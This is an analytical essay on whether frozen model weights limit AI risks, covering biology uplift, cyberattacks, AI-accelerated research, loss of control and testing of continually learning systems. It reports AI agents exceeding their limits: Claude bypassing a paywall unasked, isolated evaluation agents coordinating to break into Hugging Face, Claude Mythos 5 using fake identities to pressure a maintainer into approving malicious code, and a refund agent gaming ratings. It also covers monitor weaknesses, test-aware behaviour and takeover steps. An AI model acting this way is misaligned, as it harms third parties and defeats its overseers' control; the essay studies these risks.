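The best-known case for calm about AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. Those technologies changed nearly everything, but took decades to do it.

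The essay's argument doesn't require models to stay weak. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor, and individuals start using those for simple things. People adapt what they do to the technology only later. He sees a big gap between models and products, and points out that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. Each stage takes time, and the essay argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which gives regulators and everyone else a chance to react.

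Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. For instance, a filter that catches fraudulent emails works whether a person or a model wrote them.

They are expanding their view into a book and have since compared it with that of AI 2027 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Both have also worked on better measurement, co-writing the study of agent reliability by Rabanser and colleagues (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

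All this is a good reason to expect slow effects where somebody has to buy an AI system, learn to trust it and reorganise work around it, but a weaker one where those steps aren't needed. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out without training staff or satisfying a regulator. AI developers also adopt their own models quickly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026.

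The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, agrees that pre-release tests are a poor guide to how a system will perform in use. But it treats this as a reason for more caution, because tests can miss dangerous abilities.

### How an unreliable system can still do harm

Employers need systems that are right nearly every time, but some harms require only one success. No honest business could sell a product that fails 99.9% of the time, but a fraudster with that failure rate would still find 1,000 victims by sending a million messages, and each failed message costs almost nothing. Low reliability offers much better protection when each failure is expensive or likely to get the attacker caught.

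Some attacks also benefit from automatic checking. Models can get a lot of practice at breaking into computers because the attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked. The same quick feedback helps an agent correct itself during a real attack. Defenders can also check whether a repair blocks a known attack, but they still have to install it on every machine. Feedback on a plan to manipulate an election is much slower and less certain, so models may improve more slowly at that kind of attack.

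Unreliable agents can also cause harm that nobody intends. If, hypothetically, 30,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and one action in ten million does serious damage, there will be about three damaging actions a day. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks would almost certainly miss an error that rare. An office that makes its agents slightly more reliable may also start checking their work less and end up with more accidents.

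Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which also lists other recent incidents, reports a minor real case in which Claude bypassed a paywall to get Georgia's vote totals during a statistics project inside Anthropic. Nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says Claude didn't reach any voter registration system or individual records.

### Biology

The main fear about biology is that a model could help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. This looks plausible because leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. But laboratory work also takes manual skill, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may misunderstand the answer.

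Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on a series of tasks modelled on virus research. Both groups could use the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

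The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with models to six points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group.

The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. People with a model did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant amount. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that having a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

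The trial is the best evidence for the reassuring argument. It shows that very good benchmark scores needn't make a beginner much better at practical work, as the Oxford trial found for medical advice. It provides little evidence about frozen weights, because the novices could remember what they had learned from one day to the next, even if the models couldn't. When people share a job with a model, they can do the learning that needs to last.

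The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar one with newer models. A 2026 model may be better at asking a beginner for missing details or spotting a mistake in a photo. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and may lack only some piece of knowledge. The trial is therefore fairly reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models but only slightly reassuring about beginners using current ones, and it doesn't address the risk from experts.

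### Cyberattacks

An agent can attack a computer without doing any physical work. It works with text and code, which language models handle best, and it can often retry a failed step within seconds.

A complete attack may still involve many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network where an attack takes 32. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step and gets only one try, its chance of completing all of them is

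0.95^32 ≈ 19%

If it can retry each failed step once, its chance of getting through a step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of completing the attack rises to

0.9975^32 ≈ 92%

This assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first and that a failure doesn't alert anyone. A real company might notice the first failed step and shut the attacker out. But where defenders are slow to notice, an agent can succeed without being very reliable.

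In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This incident provided stronger evidence than a simulation could. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation would score them.

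These agents had fixed weights, yet they succeeded against a real company that was not part of a benchmark. The message board let each agent use what others had found, which may have made up for some of what they couldn't learn individually. This external memory only had to last a few days. An attack can be over before forgetting becomes a problem, whereas an office agent has to remember its suppliers for years.

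We can't estimate a success rate from one incident, and few criminals could afford to run 1,200 of the most capable agents. Hugging Face's defences also detected the intrusion, though they didn't prevent it. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended and four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible.

AISI has also tested agents on the live internet, in 122 runs. Bot Mutiny reports that, by Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during an AISI test and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Even if none of the 122 runs caused harm, the true rate of harmful runs could be as high as 2.4%, at the 95% confidence level.

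Making models less capable of cyberattacks can also leave defenders worse off. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face couldn't use leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. The US government had required the American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort by supporters of open models, but Hugging Face's problem was real.

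These limits therefore offer little protection against cyberattacks. Poor reliability still makes attacks more expensive and easier to detect, but a model with frozen weights can already carry out a serious one. The damage depends more on how well companies protect their systems and how soon they notice an intruder than on whether the model learns anything lasting from the attempt.

### Faster AI research

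If a model speeds up AI research, methods that remove present limits could arrive sooner, which matters for all the other risks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up this research. From August to October, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

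By one estimate, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate measures progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

The interval doesn't include all of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

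Low early scores could make steady improvement look like acceleration. If the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, progress became 1.9 times as fast. If better testing of the older models would have shown an earlier rise of 13.6 points a year, progress became only 1.4 times as fast, with the same recent gains.

The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Zvi points out that one could argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace didn't change. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

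Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give competitors "a road map". METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. The lack of payment and the extra review are reasons to take METR's judgment seriously, but readers still have to trust it on the main question.

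### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI, but calls this very uncertain. It is confident that the cause isn't faster growth in the computing power used to train models.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR's earlier trial with software developers also showed that people can badly misjudge how much time they save.

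Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the effect from output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that code is as useful per line as it was before 2025 and no more verbose, which is doubtful, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

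Another possibility is that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI, and compute means computing power for research and development. If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast.

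Tadepalli thinks a company would do both, because a researcher with more ideas needs more computing power to test them. Labour would then account for 55% of the acceleration and compute for the other 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% leaves AI's direct contribution at 0.55 × 80% = 44%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can give researchers more compute for experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

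The split depends on how easily Anthropic could get more chips or take them from other uses. If chips were scarce, Anthropic would have added less research compute, and AI's share would be higher than 44%. It also isn't obvious that compute should get the credit for the rest, since on this account Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful.

The explanation matters more for how fast Anthropic's models will improve than for how capable they are today. If AI labour drives nearly all of the acceleration, better models could speed up research even when the supply of chips grows slowly. If compute drives almost half of it, progress depends more on buying chips, and governments could slow it by limiting compute for research, as Tadepalli suggests.

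### What faster research means for the two limits

METR's central figure is based on benchmarks, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated. But the figure could also understate AI's effects in the real world, since METR notes in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than those effects.

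Models help with AI research despite their frozen weights. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, and Ghaffary reports that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. Staff remember last month's experiments and decide what to try next, while the model writes and runs much of the code. The model's lack of lasting learning therefore limits it less than it would if the model worked alone.

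It may be a bigger obstacle to removing people altogether. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

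The claim that further scaling won't change the limits therefore looks weakest for AI research. Scaling alone may not produce continual learning, but models that speed up ordinary research could help people find a method that does. How much they would help is unclear, because models are bad at choosing promising research directions. The two limits offer some reassurance that AI research won't be fully automated soon, but very little about how fast people can advance it with AI's help.

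### Loss of control

In the most serious scenario, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and nobody has a practical way to stop them. This would take several steps, some of which depend on lasting learning much more than others.

| What the system would have to do | How much frozen weights would hold it back |
|---|---|
| Pursue a goal its developer didn't intend | Not at all, because training may already have produced the tendency |
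| Get past the restrictions on it | Little, because one success can be enough |
| Get money and computing power | Perhaps little, if it can make many cheap attempts |
| Hide what it is doing for months | More, because it has to keep its plans in notes or work them out again |
| Keep going while people adapt to it | Most, because it has to adapt as well |
| Help develop a more capable successor | Little, because training gives the successor new weights |

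The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past the restrictions on them without learning anything lasting. They didn't have to survive a long struggle, though, because OpenAI moved to contain them once it realised that its agents were probably responsible.

In a longer struggle, frozen weights would give people an advantage. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses until somebody trains a new version. Human experts could keep beating the Go program KataGo with the same trick because no copy of it learned from its defeats. People who found a similar weakness in a runaway AI system could keep using it, unless the system could describe the problem in its notes well enough to avoid it. People might also be able to read those notes.

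The same weakness affects AI systems that monitor other agents. A frozen monitor will keep missing the same kind of misbehaviour until its developer notices. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several in the version in place up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

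A system also may not need continual learning if it can get help from people or from its own successors. An AI system that does useful research has a good chance of influencing the next model even if it forgets every conversation. It could also influence later models by accident, for example by writing a faulty test that they learn to exploit.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July 2026 was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. According to KSL, METR also thought Anthropic's public report understated how much research was accelerating.

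Frozen weights probably make a long, independent takeover by an AI system harder. They do much less to prevent a short escape or to stop models from helping to build more capable ones. The protection lasts only while developers keep the weights fixed and notes remain a poor substitute for learning.

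## What happens to safety testing when deployed systems learn?

Fixed weights also help safety testers. If a model can't change after release, they can examine it once and know that their results describe the model people are using. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Developers keep improving their models, but on a separate copy that they can test before it replaces the old one.

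### A coding assistant that keeps learning

The Oxford essay uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before its release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, has only a limited ability to exploit known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. If CodeBot's weights are frozen, users get that same CodeBot until version 2 comes out.

Now suppose that CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, users have a model that nobody has tested or decided to release. It may have picked up dangerous skills from security researchers who discussed flaws with it for legitimate reasons. It may also refuse less often. Most users who object to a refusal are telling the truth, for example when they say they are testing their own company's security. If training rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot will learn to give in to objections,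 including those from the few users who are lying. It could even learn to be more careful when a conversation looks like a test, which would hide the other changes from testers.

If each customer has a separate copy, the copies can change in different ways. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that there could then be at least as many models as users. If a thorough test costs $1,400, about the price of ten runs of the GAIA benchmark, then testing 10,000 customers' copies monthly would cost $14 million each time.

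CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the essay's author thinks leading models are still far from learning like this at scale. But agents that keep notes can already drift in some of the same ways.

### Notes can change behaviour too

The essay treats memory as a separate and easier problem, because bad notes are easier to remove than bad lessons in the weights. But test results apply only while the system behaves as it did in the test, and notes can change its behaviour even when the weights stay fixed.

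Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents built on seven models take notes while doing harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones. These are the shares of harmful web tasks that three of the models carried out:

| Model | Without notes | With notes from harmless tasks | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
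| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and these had little effect. So the content of the notes must have mattered, probably because they described how to get things done and never when to stop. Some of the increase came from greater competence, because the notes also helped agents avoid formatting mistakes that had kept them from completing a harmful task. That was the main reason in 9% of the web cases where notes made Claude's behaviour unsafe, and in 39% of the household ones. Adding records of past refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused more harmless requests.

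In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in a coding agent built on an open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

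Experience can also change what an agent is in effect trying to achieve. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began handing out refunds to get more high ratings. A safety test at round 50 would have missed the problem. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

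Notes can also leak information. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical office's assistant that answers one diabetic patient using details from another's records. To measure this kind of failure, they gave an agent the same 40 requests after every 200 interactions and counted only violations that occurred only when the agent had memory. In two simulated offices, the violation rate rose to 30–50% for several memory systems that searched widely through old records. It mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favoured recent exchanges.

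Those rates would be far too high as estimates for ordinary use, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused problems in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend. Agents running the newer models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also exposed passwords and other credentials more often as harmless notes from software work accumulated, though Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase.

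### Refusals after further training

Catastrophic forgetting can affect a model's refusals as well as its skills. Shao and colleagues tested several open models before and after the models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, and all became less safe. Safety declined gradually in the two models the researchers followed over 200 training steps. One agent that operated a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this training but did neither afterwards.

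The damage was hard to repair. In a model with 7 billion weights, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. These models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and their self-training aimed only at better performance. A developer that mixed safety examples into every update might lose much less safety. The experiments show that ordinary training can weaken refusals, but not how quickly this would happen in a carefully managed commercial model.

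### When to test again

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends that developers of high-risk systems repeat their evaluations after changes to the model, its data, its prompts or its users. This applies even if the weights stay the same. But an agent that writes notes all day is constantly changing, so its developer needs a rule for when to test it again.

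Testing at fixed intervals is simple, but the refund agent could go wrong the day after a test. The alternative is to test whenever a measure of the system's behaviour moves too far, which can miss slow drift. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses 1% of its safety compliance with each update. After 50 updates, it retains

0.99^50 ≈ 61%

of its original compliance. An alarm that sounds only when one update causes a 2% drop would stay silent throughout.

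Comparing each version with the original, rather than with the previous version, would catch a gradual decline much sooner. Suppose a system originally refuses 95% of harmful requests. After one update it refuses about 94%, and testers would need roughly 9,000 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After 11 updates it refuses about 85%, and 140 requests per version would be enough. This method works well for gradual drift but can't predict a sudden change.

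If a model is tested often and learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Testers can avoid this by using a copy with learning switched off and keeping the test conversations out of later training.

Testing updates before they take effect also means rejecting some useful ones. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured this effect for agents that act in a physical environment. An agent that accepted every upgrade completed 72.9% of its tasks but activated every unsafe upgrade it received. One that checked upgrades first activated no unsafe ones and completed 67.4%, while one that never upgraded completed 65.5%. Checking upgrades thus lost 5.5 points, about three quarters of the gain from accepting them all, though the paper describes the loss as modest. That fraction is a rough estimate, because even the 5.5-point difference could be due to chance.

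*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching how strict the checks are to the possible harm, so an assistant that can only read documents would get updates faster than one with access to powerful tools. It also recommends adding every past failure to the test set and trying each update on a small share of real traffic before releasing it to everyone.

### Restricting, recording and undoing changes

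Another approach is to limit what can change. The Oxford essay suggests putting safety behaviour in a stable part of the network and letting only other parts learn. Nobody yet knows how to separate these parts reliably. The essay also proposes checking after each update that the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but says the tools for this don't exist.

Limits outside the model are easier to keep in place. If the office's payment software requires a second signature on invoices over £5,000, the model can't learn to bypass the rule unless it finds a flaw in the software. The rule protects the office from large wrong payments, though not from many small ones.

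For everything else, developers need a record of what changed. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends keeping versions of both notes and weights that can be restored separately, and tracing every harmful decision to the note, tool result or update that came before it. In the refund simulation, Shao and colleagues used the logs to find the request from which the agent had learned its bad habit. Restoring the earlier notes would have removed the habit but not recovered the money.

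Monitoring can stop some mistakes before they happen. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the notes an agent has retrieved and predicts whether its answer will break a rule. It caught 97% of violations in the simulated medical office and 98% in the simulated university. The reported scores imply that roughly half of its alarms in the medical office were false, as were about 60% in the university. The share of false alarms would be higher in ordinary use, where real violations are rarer. Wilf-Townsend adds that continuously monitoring each person's copy of a system could raise serious privacy concerns.

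Developers could avoid many of these problems by freezing the whole system. *Position* (2026), which argues for continual reinforcement learning, objects that a fixed system becomes less safe as the world changes. This is a good argument for updating systems, but a weaker one for updating them continuously, because a developer can respond to most changes by testing and releasing a new version.

### What the law treats as a new system

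Wilf-Townsend argues that much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product. For example, some rules apply only to models whose original training used more than a certain amount of computation, but that amount reveals little about what a model has learned since. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) similarly predicts that continual learning will weaken rules aimed at individual models.

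The EU's AI Act does provide for systems that learn, but only in some areas. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, they must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. (The EU has since amended this article, and the page doesn't yet show the new wording.)

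A provider can therefore get approval for a planned range of changes, but their effects on other systems may be hard to foresee. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and others use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm levels. A planned update makes the risk scores more accurate. The unchanged systems now receive scores unlike those in their tests and may perform worse. The hospital's combined system may then be less safe, even though no single system has had a substantial modification. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on substantial modifications, and the high-risk rules won't apply until late 2027 or 2028.

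General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under different rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. On-the-job learning would almost never reach that level. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts the threshold for the most capable models at a third of 10^25 operations. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens of company records takes

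6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 operations,

more than 5,000 times too few. Computation is a poor measure of changes in safety, since a short period of training can weaken refusals.

The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that further training by the original developer never legally creates a new model, however much the model learns after release. The developer must still keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risks, assess and reduce them.

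Developers' risk assessments also refer to particular versions. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, covered the models as of 15 July 2026. If a model learned every day, the date of an assessment would matter because the model could change from one day to the next.

Responsibility for harm would also be harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change but is probably the least able of the three to notice it.

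### Is lost certification the main cost?

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) begin *In-Cell Learning* by claiming that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is lost certification rather than computing time. They reason that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact file, and ordinary training produces a different one.

The introduction gives no citation or cost estimate for this claim. It is plausible for a medical system that needs a new conformity assessment, but much less plausible for a product like Cursor's Composer, which the company can retrain, test and release several times a day without outside approval. Forgetting and unreliable feedback would remain expensive problems even if certification were free.

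Liu and colleagues' solution lets a model learn without changing its released file. Developers often shrink a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. If the nearest available values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for example, anything between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The method stores new knowledge in a separate file that can move a weight within its range, such as from 0.3 to 0.34. Rounding the weight again still gives 0.3, and removing the separate file restores the original model exactly.

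The model still behaves differently while the extra file is in use. Over one series of updates, its score on the HellaSwag benchmark fell by 13.7 points. Liu and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the original model's test results carry over to the updated model. Their method lets an operator reliably return to the version that testers approved, but the updated version needs its own tests.
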